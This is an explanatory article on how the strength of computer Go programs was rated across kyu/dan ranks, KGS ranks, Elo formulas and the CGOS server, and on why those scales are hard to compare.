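# How computer Go strength was rated, and how far the rating scales can be compared

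## What do kyu, dan and Elo ratings measure?

Computer Go is the development and study of programs that play Go, a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Over some forty years, developers and testers have rated these programs on several scales. They first used amateur grades, called kyu and dan, and later used ranks on KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other, and Elo points on CGOS, a server for programs only. Professional players have ratings on the website Goratings, and the company DeepMind built another Elo scale for its program AlphaGo. Measuring how fast programs improved, or how far AlphaGo moved ahead of earlier programs, requires converting between these scales, which do not all measure the same thing. The difference between two players' kyu or dan ranks indicates how many extra moves the weaker player needs for an even game,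 while the difference between their Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

### Stones, komi and ranks

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid, with Black going first. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones captures and removes them. When neither player sees anything more to gain, both pass, and the player who has enclosed more of the board wins by a margin counted in points.

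Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in a game between equals White receives compensation points, called komi. The first move is worth about 7 points according to the British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps*, and tournaments often use a half-point value such as 7.5 to rule out draws. In 2002 the directors of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional association, voted to raise komi from 5.5 to 6.5 points. The Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002) gives as the main reason a survey of about 15,000 tournament games, of which Black had won 51.86%.

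Amateur Go ranks are based on handicaps. On the scale in KGS's *Rating System*, a beginner is 30 kyu, the numbers count down to 1 kyu, and then they count up from 1 dan to 9 dan. When players are two or more ranks apart, the weaker one takes Black and places one handicap stone per rank of difference before White's first move. There is no rank zero, so a 2 dan is four ranks above a 3 kyu and gives four stones. When players are one rank apart, the weaker one just takes Black, and White gets only half a point of komi, as the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* describes. Calling a program 3 dan therefore implies that it wins about half its games when it gives two stones to a 1 dan.

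A handicap of K stones is worth less than K extra moves. The Go blogger antti (2020) worked through the arithmetic in *Table*, supposing that fair komi is 6.5 points. To swap the two sides' positions at the start of a game, Black would have to pass once and White would have to hand over 13 points, which cancels White's 6.5 and gives Black the same amount. An extra move is therefore worth 13 points, twice komi. Dropping komi in a one-rank game gives the weaker player only half of that, and each further stone adds a full move. So K handicap stones equal K − 0.5 extra moves without komi, or K − 1 if White keeps full komi.

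Traditional handicaps therefore do not add up across ranks. If A wins half the games against B when giving one stone, and B does the same against C, the two handicaps sum to 13 points. But A is two ranks above C and so gives C two stones, worth 19.5 points, which is 6.5 points too many. A contributor to the forum thread *Handicap Stone Question* made the opposite complaint, that traditional handicaps favour White, and proposed giving n + 1 stones and keeping komi when the gap is n ranks. Both are right by their own definitions of a rank, which antti took to be the half move given in a one-rank game and the forum contributor took to be a full move.

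To test whether later handicap stones are worth as much as early ones, antti used KataGo, a strong program that estimates the score as well as the winner, to find the komi that would make each handicap even. The estimates ranged from 21.5 points for two stones to 122.5 for nine. Dividing each by K − 0.5, where K is the number of stones, always gives between 14.0 and 14.7 points, so on this evidence the stone is a fairly steady unit. The estimates for large handicaps are less reliable. One commenter doubted that KataGo had trained much on them, and another cited a 1969 book that valued nine stones at about 140 points.

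Professional associations award a separate series of dan titles, from 1p to 9p. The British Go Association equates 1p with an amateur 7 dan and 9p with a notional amateur 9 dan, so the eight steps between them span only about two stones. "9 dan" without a qualifier can therefore mean either the professional title or the amateur grade.

Amateur ranks have no common calibration either. The Nihon Ki-in's *Dan and Kyu ranks* starts beginners at 25 kyu, while the British Go Association starts them at about 35 kyu. Administrators can also change the spacing between ranks without any change in how people play. The server OGS re-scaled its ranks in early 2021, and a user, S_Alexander (2021), polled active players and fitted a line to their old and new ranks. On that line, 30 kyu became about 21 kyu, 7 dan stayed the same, and four old ranks corresponded to about three new ones.

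### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, designed his system for chess. It gives each player one number, and the difference D between two numbers fixes the stronger player's chance of winning:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

| Lead D | Chance of winning | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 230 | 79.0% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
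| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |

A program rated 1850 should win about 79 games in 100 against one rated 1620, because its lead is 230 points and 1/(1 + 10^(−230/400)) = 1/1.266 ≈ 0.79.

The formula can also be rearranged to estimate the rating difference from a win rate, as D = 400 × log₁₀(P/(1 − P)). According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a neural network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained in 2014 beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 315 points. These estimates are less reliable at very high win rates, where one more win can change the result a lot. In a match of a hundred games, going from 50 wins to 51 adds 7 points, while going from 98 to 99 adds 122.

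Some ratings called Elo use a different curve. The table in GoBase's *Introduction to the ELO rating system* follows a normal distribution and gives a player with a 200-point lead an 84% chance of winning, compared with 76% on the curve above. François Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, compares the two curves when A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The curve above predicts that A beats C 94.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 95.4%. He also warns that the European and American Go associations' ratings are not Elo ratings in this sense and need to be converted first.

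### An arbitrary zero, and a pool

The formula uses only the difference D between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone on a list changes none of the predictions. Franco Pratesi, in *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*, calls any such scale "open-ended floating". Go rating systems give 1 dan different values. The East German Go commission, which adopted an Elo system in 1989, put it at 2000. The European system that followed puts it at 2100, and GoBase uses 1900 in its worked examples.

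Rating differences are calculated from game results, so they are meaningful only within a rating pool, the set of players whose games against one another determine the ratings. Two pools whose members never play each other have no common scale. A program rated 2500 on a server for programs and a professional rated 2500 on a list of professionals may differ greatly in strength, and the two lists give no way to calculate the gap.

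### A rank is not an Elo gap

To get from handicaps to probabilities one needs an exchange rate. KGS's *Rating System Math* has one in plain view. If A plays B in an even game, A's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(\text{Rank}_B - \text{Rank}_A)}}$$

This is the Elo curve in other units, so one rank is worth 400k/ln 10 Elo points, or about 174 times k. KGS varies k with the strength of the players. The Elo value of one rank is disputed, and the estimates Labelle collected range from about 50 to about 300 points.

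Ranks and Elo ratings also need different tests. A claimed gap of six ranks is easy to check by giving the weaker player six handicap stones, which should bring the results near 50–50. Even games, played without a handicap, would reveal little about a gap that large, because at 230 Elo points per rank the weaker player would win only about one in 2,800. A gap of a third of a stone is better measured with a long run of even games, because no whole number of handicap stones matches it.

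### Updating, fitting and anchors

The older way to compute ratings updates them after each game and doesn't use that game again. GoBase gives the rule as new rating = old rating + C × (S − Sₑ), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Sₑ is the expected score, and C caps the change. With C at 30, a player facing someone 200 points stronger has an expected score of 0.24, so if they win, they gain about 23 points and the opponent loses as many.

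The harm from this forgetting is clearest with newcomers, a case Rémi Coulom describes in *Whole-History Rating*. In an invented example, A and B both enter at 1500 and play each other. A wins 76 games in 100, which moves them to about 1600 and 1400. A then plays G, an established program that the organisers hold at 1800, and wins 64 games in 100, which raises A to about 1900. B has not played since and stays at 1400. The ratings now imply that A would beat B 95% of the time, although the only evidence about the pair is still their own games, of which A won 76%.

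Fitting all the recorded results at once removes the contradiction, because the method searches for the set of ratings that makes those results most probable. A must be rated 200 points above B and 100 above G, which gives G 1800, A 1900 and B 1700. B's rating changes by 300 points even though B has played no more games.

G is the anchor, a player whose rating the organisers fix so that the other ratings have a reference point. If they fixed G at 0 instead, the list would read 0, 100 and −100, and the predictions would be the same. The anchor's strength needs to stay constant, because if G moves to a faster computer and plays better while its rating stays at 1800, everyone else's rating falls. The ratings also predict that B, who never played G, would win 36% of their games. This prediction assumes additivity, meaning that the gap from B to G equals the gap from B to A plus the gap from A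 to G, which may not hold between programs of different kinds.

*Bayesian Elo Rating* describes BayesElo, Coulom's widely used whole-record program. The best-fitting rating for a player who never loses would be infinite, so BayesElo starts from a prior assumption that ratings are close together, and it takes many games to produce a large gap. It puts the winner 82 points ahead after a single win and 338 points ahead after ten straight wins. An earlier program, Elostat, gave 600 in both cases. The prior is sensible, but it pulls ratings closer together when there are few games.

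BayesElo also assumes that players' strength never changes. Coulom's later method, whole-history rating (WHR), fits each player's strength as a curve over time. In his test on 2.3 million even games from KGS, WHR predicted the winner 55.79% of the time, against 55.67% for BayesElo and 55.12% for basic game-by-game Elo. The margins are small, but KGS pairs players of similar strength, so most of the games were close to coin flips. The order of the methods is statistically solid.

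KGS recomputes ranks from the last 180 days of games, so a player's rank can rise while they are away if their old opponents keep improving. Contributors to the forum thread *Oddities in KGS ranking system* discuss this drift, which puzzles users. One of them thinks servers that update ratings after each game have a worse fault, because they treat the current rating as exact and so let every misranked player do lasting damage to opponents' ratings.

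### The programs

Nearly all the programs whose ratings matter here used one of three designs. The oldest relied on hand-written Go knowledge and local search. From 2006 the leading programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which judges a move by playing out many simulated continuations. The third design added neural networks to MCTS. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used a "policy" network to propose moves and a "value" network to evaluate positions. The paper reports that AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, the first win by a program over a human professional on the full-sized board.

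| Program | Type | Period |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | Hand-written knowledge and local search | 1989–2009 |
| Many Faces of Go | Hand-written knowledge; MCTS added in 2008 | 1980s–2010s |
| Crazy Stone | MCTS; neural networks from 2016 | From 2006 |
| Fuego | MCTS, open source | From 2008 |
| Zen | MCTS; neural networks from 2016 | From 2009 |
| Pachi | MCTS, open source | From about 2010 |
| Darkforest | Move-predicting network, then combined with MCTS | 2015–2016 |
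| AlphaGo Fan | Policy and value networks with MCTS | October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Same design, stronger networks | March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Single network with MCTS; training began from human games | December 2016–May 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Single network with MCTS; trained on self-play only | October 2017 |
| Leela Zero | Open-source version of the AlphaGo Zero method | 2017–2021 |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook's open-source version of the same approach | 2018–2019 |
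| KataGo | Self-play network with MCTS; also predicts the score | From 2019 |

A rating applies to one version of a program, running on one computer with a given time to think, but a single name in this table covers many versions and setups. For example, the WHR ratings fitted to the KGS games of Crazy Stone, Coulom's own program, rise markedly during 2007 alone.

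## How did programs earn amateur dan ranks, and are those ranks comparable?

A player earns an amateur rank by playing many games against people who already have one. Few programs did that before they began playing on KGS in the 2000s. Until then, people judged a program's strength by its programmers' estimates, tournaments against other programs, and handicap games against strong humans.

### Before KGS

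The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* begins with a program that Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968, which could just beat a beginner. Jon Diamond's program, which played in the first match between two programs in 1973, was at about 20 to 25 kyu, and Interim.2, by Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox, beat a 22 kyu player in 1978. Each of these grades rests on a few games and somebody's judgement. In the 1980s, Wilcox's later program Nemesis became the first to enter a human tournament, at the Massachusetts Go Club. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, considered the data from before programs played on KGS poor, because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so never got ratings.

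Tournaments between programs were more common. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* lists the top finishers from 1984 to 2001. HandTalk, for example, won the International Computer Go Congress in 1995, 1996 and 1997. An order of finish doesn't show how strong the programs were, because it would be the same if every entrant had been five stones stronger. Fotland combined many years of results into one ordering on the website of his company, Smart Games, giving each year two thirds of the weight of the following year. That ordering still doesn't show how much stronger one program was than another.

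UCSF's *The Computer Go Ladder* describes an attempt to measure those distances. The ladder ranked programs, and an author who had improved a program could challenge the one below it to raise the number of handicap stones between them. On the published 19×19 ladder, which has 14 programs, every recorded handicap is zero, so in practice this ladder, too, showed only the programs' order.

Handicap games against humans connected programs to the amateur scale. The best known were the Ing Foundation's challenge matches. The foundation, a Taiwanese sponsor, ran a yearly computer tournament from 1985 to 2000. The winning program played one game against each of three inseis, trainee professionals in their early teens, and earned a prize if it won two. The prizes rose as the handicap fell, from 100,000 Taiwanese dollars at 17 stones to 40 million for an even match. According to Nick Wedd, who compiled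 the list of human–computer games at computer-go.info, programs won the prizes at 17, 15, 13 and 11 stones. Three different programs tried at nine stones, in 1998, 1999 and 2000, and each lost all its games.

Wedd also drew a graph of these games. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains how he turned a game into a rank. He counted one amateur rank as one stone and a handicap of n stones as n − ½ stones. He counted each professional grade as a third of a stone, from 1p at 6⅓ dan to 9p at 9 dan. The last column of this table applies his arithmetic to five events.

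| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result | Program rank that would make the game even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5 dans | 17 stones | Program won 3–0 | 12–13 kyu |
| November 1997 | HandTalk | Three inseis, about 6 dan | 11 stones | Program won 2–1 | 5–6 kyu |
| August 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Martin Müller, 5 dan | 29 stones | Program lost | 24–25 kyu |
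| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8p | 9 stones | Program won | About 1 kyu |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9p | 4 stones | Program won | 5–6 dan |

A rank inferred from a single game is only a loose bound. Wedd treats a win as slight evidence that the program was no more than a stone weaker than that rank, and a loss as slight evidence that it was no more than a stone stronger. Opponents in the Ing matches also varied, from 5 dans in 1991 to 12-year-old 3 dans in 1993 and youth champions aged nine and ten in 1995, so a smaller winning handicap did not always mean a stronger program.

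MoGo ran on 800 nodes with four cores each when it beat Kim, who guessed its strength at 2 to 3 dan. Six weeks later, Kim gave it seven stones and beat it twice, which by Wedd's arithmetic suggests that it was weaker than about 2 dan. Together, the two matches put MoGo between 1 kyu and 2 dan, a little below Kim's guess. However, MoGo had only 200 nodes in the second match, and in one of its losses it chased a hopeless capture from move 39 to move 73.

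The 29-stone game doesn't fit the program's other results. Many Faces of Go won the Ing tournament three months later, and Smart Games' *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12* reports that version 11 held a 6 kyu diploma from the Nihon Ki-in, awarded after test games against rated Japanese players and some play against a 9 dan professional. Müller wrote Go programs himself and presumably knew their weaknesses, which may explain the difference.

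In July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur, beat HandTalk while giving it 17 stones. Eight months earlier, two of three inseis had lost to it while giving 11. Wedd calculates that HandTalk was 5 or 6 kyu based on the inseis' results, but 21 kyu or below based on Gailly's win. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thinks it mattered more that Gailly had spent many games learning to exploit the program. Wedd estimates that such practice could be worth nine stones or even more. *Computer Go Game Records* (Müller, 2003) lists earlier games between the two, in which Gailly won by 6 points giving 13 stones and by 117 points giving 14.

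So a handicap result from the 1990s depends heavily on who the human opponent was and whether they had played the program before. It could be off by ten ranks or more, and nobody can now correct for the error.

### How KGS computes a rank

On KGS, anyone can play against a program at any hour, so a program can play hundreds of games against ranked humans in a few weeks. The server ranks it the same way it ranks a person.

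The calculation starts from the curve in the previous section, in which k sets how much one rank is worth. In a handicap game KGS first lowers White's rank by one for each stone, and it also adjusts for any unusual komi. Suppose that a 3 dan gives two stones to a 1 kyu, who is three ranks below. The calculation treats White as a 1 dan, one rank ahead. If k is 1, a round number chosen for illustration, White's chance is

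$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

With three stones it would be 50%. KGS acknowledges that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear. The system ignores games with more than six stones, games on smaller boards, and games that the players have marked as free (unranked).

The server then searches for the rank that makes a player's actual results most probable. If a player has beaten a 1 dan twice and lost to a 1 dan once, the probability of those results is P²(1 − P), where P is the player's chance of beating a 1 dan. This probability is greatest when P is 2/3. With k at 1, the curve gives that chance to a player ln 2 ≈ 0.7 ranks above the opponent, so this player is ranked 0.7 above 1 dan. Changing one player's rank alters the probabilities for all of that player's opponents, so KGS continually recalculates everyone's rank, adding new games on each pass.

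KGS weights each game by its age, then multiplies that weight by its confidence in the opponent's rank. That confidence comes from graphing how probable the opponent's results would be at each possible rank. A sharp peak means high confidence, because no other rank explains the results nearly as well. In KGS's example, a player has beaten a 9 kyu and lost to a 1 kyu. The best estimate is 5 kyu, halfway between, but the true rank could easily lie anywhere from 8 kyu to 2 kyu, so the server adds a question mark. The mark usually goes away after two or three wins and as many losses in close games. For a player with no losses, KGS displays a guess based on their strongest win.

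This determines only the differences between ranks. To place everyone between 30 kyu and 9 dan, the server uses anchors, which are regular players with stable ranks to whom KGS has also assigned a fixed rank. According to KGS's *Anchors*, the server finally shifts every rank by the same amount so that the anchors' average computed rank equals their average assigned rank.

Suppose three anchors are assigned 1 kyu, 2 dan and 4 dan. If 1 kyu counts as 0, 1 dan as 1 and so on, their assigned ranks are 0, 2 and 4, with an average of 2. If their computed ranks are 0.5, 2.1 and 4.6, the average is 2.4, so the server lowers everybody's rank by 0.4. The anchors end up at 0.1, 1.7 and 4.2. This adjustment keeps their average at 2 but lets individual anchors move away from their assigned ranks.

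KGS keeps the list of anchors secret. When it was public, the anchors began playing fewer ranked games and choosing days when they were playing well. From time to time KGS removes an anchor who has stopped playing or started to improve, and adds another. Most users may then see their ranks jump or drop slightly. A program near the border between two ranks can gain or lose a dan in this way without any change to its code.

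If all the anchors slowly improved, everyone else's rank would fall, and the calculation uses no data from outside the server that would reveal the cause. KGS says its ranks are not meant to equal European, American or any other ranks.

### The ranks programs reached

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), GNU Go played at around 10 kyu, the first MCTS programs reached 2 to 3 dan within a few years, and strength then improved little beyond 4 to 5 dan despite much effort by researchers. The forum user yoyoma (2010) announced in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* that the account Zen19 was the first program to hold 3 dan on KGS for at least 20 games, after being the first to hold 1 dan and 2 dan. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) gives the KGS ranks of four versions of Darkforest, Facebook's program.

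| Date | Program or account | Rank on KGS | Time setting | Hardware or design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | GNU Go | About 10 kyu (a general estimate) | | |
| August 2010 | Many Faces of Go | 1 dan | 10 seconds a move | |
| August 2010 | Zen19 | 3 dan | Fast games | |
| August 2010 | Zen19N, the same program | Border of 1 kyu and 1 dan | 30 minutes, then five periods of 30 seconds | |
| 2011 | Zen19D | 5 dan | 15 seconds a move | 26-core cluster |
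| January 2012 | Crazy Stone | 5 dan | | |
| 2012 | Zen | 6 dan | 15 seconds a move | |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | 6 dan | | |
| From November 2015 | darkforest | 1 kyu to 1 dan | | Network without search |
| From November 2015 | darkfores1 | 2 dan | | Network without search |
| From November 2015 | darkfores2 | 3 dan | | Network without search |
| Early 2016 | darkfmcts3 | 5 dan | 13 seconds a move | darkfores2 with MCTS, 44 graphics processors |

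The first three Darkforest versions play moves that the network proposes. The last one also plays out 75,000 simulated continuations for each move. Tian and Zhu contrast darkfores2's 3 dan rank with the 4 to 5 kyu estimated for Clark and Storkey's earlier network. That estimate came from games against other programs, not humans.

The ranks in the list do not rise steadily over time. Darkforest's 5 dan in 2016 is below the 6 dan that Zen reached in 2012, although Tian and Zhu describe Darkforest as level with the best programs other than AlphaGo. The 4 to 5 dan in *Learning to Play* is also a rank or two below the highest ranks of Zen and Crazy Stone. Some of that gap comes from which figure people choose to quote.

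### What a program's KGS rank leaves out

The dates in such a list usually mark a peak. According to Grace, Sensei's Library, a Go wiki that many people cite for these dates, records when a program achieved a rank and held it for at least 20 rated games in a row. Tian and Zhu's programs played around 100 games a day, so they could play 20 in about five hours. A program's displayed rank changes with luck and as the anchors are adjusted, so the program is likely to first hold a rank during a lucky stretch, and the list doesn't show whether it fell back later. Rounding also hides differences. When yoyoma announced that Zen had reached 3 dan, another user pointed out that KGS showed it halfway between 3 and 4 dan.

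The rated program is often not the one that people could run at home. Darkforest came third in a KGS computer tournament in January 2016 with 64 graphics processors and 110,000 simulations a move, more than the rated version used. A single machine with four processors manages 5,000 simulations, nearly four halvings below the 75,000 of the 5 dan version. Grace's rough estimate is that, around the middle of the range, a program wins about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power, and that the benefit shrinks as the power grows. She adds that operators can use any hardware they like on KGS and tend to use more of it in important competitions. Fotland's rating graph for Many Faces of Go shows an experimental engine that he had not yet released.

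Time settings made a difference of at least two ranks in the table's one clean comparison. Zen19 held 3 dan in fast games, while Zen19N, the same program in slower games, stayed on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Mike Novack, another contributor to yoyoma's thread, offered an explanation based on Many Faces of Go, which played under two accounts on the same hardware, one with 10 seconds a move and the other with 30 minutes for the whole game. The average time per move was similar, but the program did better against humans at 10 seconds a move, probably because a human with 30 minutes for the whole game can save time on easy moves and use it on hard positions.

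Several players in that thread didn't believe the ranks. Bantari had watched Many Faces of Go misread captures that he thought a 15 kyu would see, and judged that it was not playing at 1 dan. A stronger player, topazg, thought Zen was much more likely to be 1 kyu to 1 dan than 3 dan. Novack answered that a program that wins half its games against 1 dans must be playing at 1 dan, however its moves look. That correctly describes what KGS measures, but it holds only for the time setting used in those games.

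MCTS made it harder for humans to learn a program's weaknesses. Wedd explains that its search is partly random, so an opponent can't rely on the program to repeat a blunder. Experience still helped at the Taiwan Open in February 2009, where MoGo played a number of humans several times each. In every match where both sides won at least one game, the human lost the first and won the rest. A program that mostly meets newcomers on KGS will therefore get a higher rank than one that mostly meets regulars.

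Results also depend on how seriously the humans play. Before Darkforest's accounts had ranks, they played free games, in which the original darkforest won 24 of 48 against 2 dans and 32 of 68 against 3 dans. On the KGS curve, those results correspond to at least 2 dan, but in ranked games it later earned only 1 kyu to 1 dan. Tian and Zhu regard the two sets of results as consistent. The samples are small, but the free-game estimate looks a rank or two too high, perhaps because strong players take games less seriously when their rank isn't at stake.

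Similar doubts came up when Zen, now with a value network, reached 8 dan on an account called Zen19K at 15 seconds a move. In the forum thread *Zen19K 8d*, yoyoma warned that one strong human who lost to it after receiving two stones seemed to have been experimenting, or even trying to give back part of the handicap. Another contributor estimated that the program would rank about 400th among professionals at 15 seconds a move, 600th with 30 minutes each and 800th with two hours or more.

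### KGS dan and other dans

A KGS rank, however accurately measured, applies only to KGS. The best evidence on how KGS ranks compare with those in other systems is a survey of Go players from March to June 2020, in which 190 people reported their ranks in up to 14 systems. *Results of the go rank survey*, by NTUST MITLab, a laboratory in Taiwan, fits a smooth curve relating ranks in each system to ranks on OGS, another server. The table shows its estimates for players who were 1 dan and 4 dan on OGS, each with one standard deviation either way. OGS re-scaled its ranks in 2021, after the survey.

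| System | Replies | Rank of an OGS 1 dan | Rank of an OGS 4 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Go Federation | 51 | 1 kyu ± 1.5 | 3.9 dan ± 1.6 |
| KGS | 88 | 1.4 dan ± 1.3 | 4.6 dan ± 1.3 |
| IGS (server) | 77 | 1.8 dan ± 1.6 | 5.1 dan ± 1.6 |
| American Go Association | 23 | 2.3 dan ± 1.5 | 5.5 dan ± 1.5 |
| Fox (Chinese server) | 94 | 3.4 dan ± 1.3 | 7.0 dan ± 1.3 |
| Tygem (Korean server) | 78 | 3.6 dan ± 2.0 | 7.1 dan ± 2.0 |
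| Taiwan | 34 | 5.0 dan ± 0.5 | 6.1 dan ± 0.5 |
| Japan | 7 | 5.5 dan ± 0.6 | 7.2 dan ± 0.6 |

By these estimates, the same player's European and Tygem ranks differ by about three and a half, and ranks can differ by more than five if the Japanese figure is right. Compared with KGS, the European rank is about one lower, the American about one higher, and the Fox and Tygem ranks two or more higher. The gap between KGS and Japan is about four ranks at the lower level and two and a half at the higher one, so no single correction works for the whole scale.

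The Japanese figures come from seven people, and their margins are narrow because the sample is small, not because the figures are precise. The players reported their own ranks, some of which may have been years out of date. Individuals can differ far more than the averages do, and one respondent reported 6 kyu on KGS and 18 kyu on Tygem. The curves are also unreliable at the top, where the best programs were. The estimated European rank rises from 3.9 to 4.1 dan and then falls to 3.8 as the OGS rank rises from 4 to 6 dan, which can't be right.

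Go organisations' comparisons mostly agree on which rank scales are stronger, that is, on which scales the same rank takes more skill. The British Go Association describes the KGS scale as slightly weaker than the European one, close to the American and rather stronger than the Japanese. According to the Australian Go Association's *AGAGoR Ratings Overview*, Australian ranks for middle dan players are about one stone stronger than Japanese ranks, one to two stones weaker than European ones and about the same as American ones.

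Fotland's comparison of Taiwanese and American ranks differs from the survey's. He lists American and Japanese ranks as a little weaker than those in China, Taiwan, Korea, Europe and on IGS. In the survey, too, the Japanese scale is weak and the European one strong, but a 1 dan title is easier to obtain in Taiwan than in America.

The Australian Go Association's rating rules show why such comparisons are only approximate. They follow the European method with small changes and keep its 2100 points for 1 dan. Each rank covers 100 points, and each handicap stone shifts a player's rating by 100 points for that game. If a player enters a tournament claiming a rank at least two stones from their rating, the association resets the rating based on the claim. These resets keep ratings in line with the ranks Australian players claim, which depend partly on local custom. The association admits that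 the resets make the underlying mathematics "dubious".

The association also publishes a second, calibrated list to offset a downward pressure on the ratings, with ratings raised until one anchor player is rated 2800. It describes the result as reasonable, but adds that one could instead treat the unadjusted ratings as approximately European ratings.

Matches between programs and ranked humans provide a small check on these conversions. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan whose European rating of about 2540 puts him between 5 and 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, both in even games with an hour each. Both programs had reached 6 dan on KGS by then. The results are consistent with European ranks being about one rank lower than KGS ranks. However, the programs may instead have been weaker at an hour a side than at 15 seconds a move, and eight games are too few to tell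 which explanation is right.

Wedd notes that the national and server ranks of the human players "differ considerably", but he plots them all on his graph as though they were the same. Grace found that Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS, so confusing two scales that are three ranks apart would misstate a program's strength by about three years of progress.

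## How did the CGOS server rate programs, and why did its ratings drift?

CGOS, the Computer Go Server, admits only programs, which play each other under one time limit and one set of rules. This avoids the problems that human opponents caused on KGS, where programs were ranked by their games against people, but it makes a program's rating depend entirely on which other programs were connected and how it did against them. In January 2021 Rémi Coulom found that the same neural network on the same hardware had earned two ratings about 450 points apart.

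### Pairing, rules and hardware

Once an operator connects a program to CGOS, the server schedules and rates the program's games automatically (computer-go.info, *Go Servers that support Go-playing bots*). Don Dailey and others wrote the original server (Nentwich 2009, *Python CGOS Client*). It offered only 9×9 games at first and added 19×19 later.

Satorian wrote in the 2017 forum thread *CGOS Bot Operators Community* that each program has 15 minutes for all its moves in a 19×19 game and loses if it runs out. The server counts every stone left on the board as alive, so a program has to capture dead stones before it passes. Operators of the program Leela had to modify the software connecting it to the server so that Leela would do this.

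Programs run on their operators' own computers, so one program can hold several ratings at once. A contributor to Satorian's thread ran Leela 0.10, a forerunner of Leela Zero, under three accounts. It was rated 2811 with no graphics card and 10,000 playouts (simulated continuations), 3063 with a modest graphics card and 50,000 playouts, and 3314 with a better card and 100,000 playouts. The highest and lowest ratings differed by 503 points, although the program was the same. Satorian suggested putting a configuration code in each account's name and keeping the hardware details in a table on the forum.

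### An anchor at 1800 and two lists

GNU Go is the anchor, and Hiroshi Yamashita, who runs CGOS, enters its rating of 1800 by hand. Yamashita keeps the anchor's strength constant by using the 32-bit build of version 3.7.10 with its playing level locked at 10. The build is 32-bit because the 64-bit one has some problems.

The 9×9 and 19×19 games have separate databases and form separate rating pools. GNU Go is rated 1800 in both, but that doesn't make the two scales equal.

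CGOS publishes a live list and a BayesElo list for each board size. It updates the live list after every game, using the rule that GoBase gives. CGOS calls the constant C in that rule the K-factor. According to Mark Boon, who tested his own program on the server in January 2009, K falls to 3.0 over a program's first 200 to 300 games. After that, a win against an equal opponent adds only 1.5 points.

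Boon noticed that a program's rating after about 200 games depended heavily on its earliest results, and that it then kept drifting for a very long time. Suppose a program is rated 100 points too low. Against correctly rated opponents with the same rating, it wins 64% of its games instead of 50%, so it gains 3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.4 points a game. The gains shrink as its rating approaches the right value, and halving the error takes about 160 games, or more than three days of continuous play if every game uses the full half hour.

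The live list probably uses the usual Elo curve. Coulom said so in an exchange with Boon (2009), who had asked why the server's table of winning chances differed from GoBase's.

As of 2017, the BayesElo list included a program after 100 games. It also keeps programs that have left the server. GOWrite's *Hactar Go Analysis* reports that its developer's 9×9 program was second among active programs, though much stronger ones had played there in the past and their results survived only on the BayesElo pages. A program can therefore lead the live list simply because stronger ones have disconnected.

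### The interruptions

CGOS was offline from 2012 to 2015, and it came back under different conditions. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) charts the highest rating on each board over the years and gives the changes in conditions.

| | Up to 2012 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per program, 19×19 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Komi, 9×9 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Rating of GNU Go | 1800 | 1800 |

The shorter time limit weakens programs that search for as long as the clock allows, but GNU Go plays as before because its level is locked. Going from 20 minutes to 15 is about two fifths of a halving on a logarithmic scale. If Grace's rough figure of 65% wins for a doubling of computing power applies, such a program lost about 45 points against GNU Go. The jump in Yamashita's 19×19 graph in 2016, when neural networks arrived, is much larger.

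On 9×9, a game that Black wins by exactly 7 points on the board used to count as a win for White. With komi at 7.0 it is a draw, so Yamashita had to change the rating calculation to handle draws.

The graph has another weakness, because Yamashita plots a program's BayesElo rating if it has one and its live rating otherwise. A later adjustment to the live list showed that the two ratings can differ by more than 500 points for the same program.

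### Crazy Stone meets its older self

Coulom (2021) reported in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, on 6 January 2021, that he had trained a much stronger 19×19 network for Crazy Stone and connected it the day before. It won almost 100% of its games against the version he had connected three years earlier, yet its CGOS rating was lower. Both the live ratings and the BayesElo list seemed to have drifted.

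The cleanest test of rating drift would have been to reconnect CrazyStone-18.04, but Coulom could not easily compile it because it relied on TensorFlow, a software library he had stopped using. Instead he connected CrazyStone-57-TiV, the first version without TensorFlow, in the same month that Yamashita (2021) published the server's code in *CGOS source on github*. Coulom expected it to be at least as strong as CrazyStone-18.04 but predicted that it would get a much lower rating.

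The prediction was correct. Coulom checked and found that the two accounts used the same neural network and hardware. Details such as time management might have changed, but he thought the accounts were almost equally strong, with the newer one perhaps a little stronger. On 21 January, Yamashita's BayesElo list had the old account at 4065 and the new one at 3618. Taken literally, that 447-point gap means the old account would win 93% of games against the new one, even though both used the same network.

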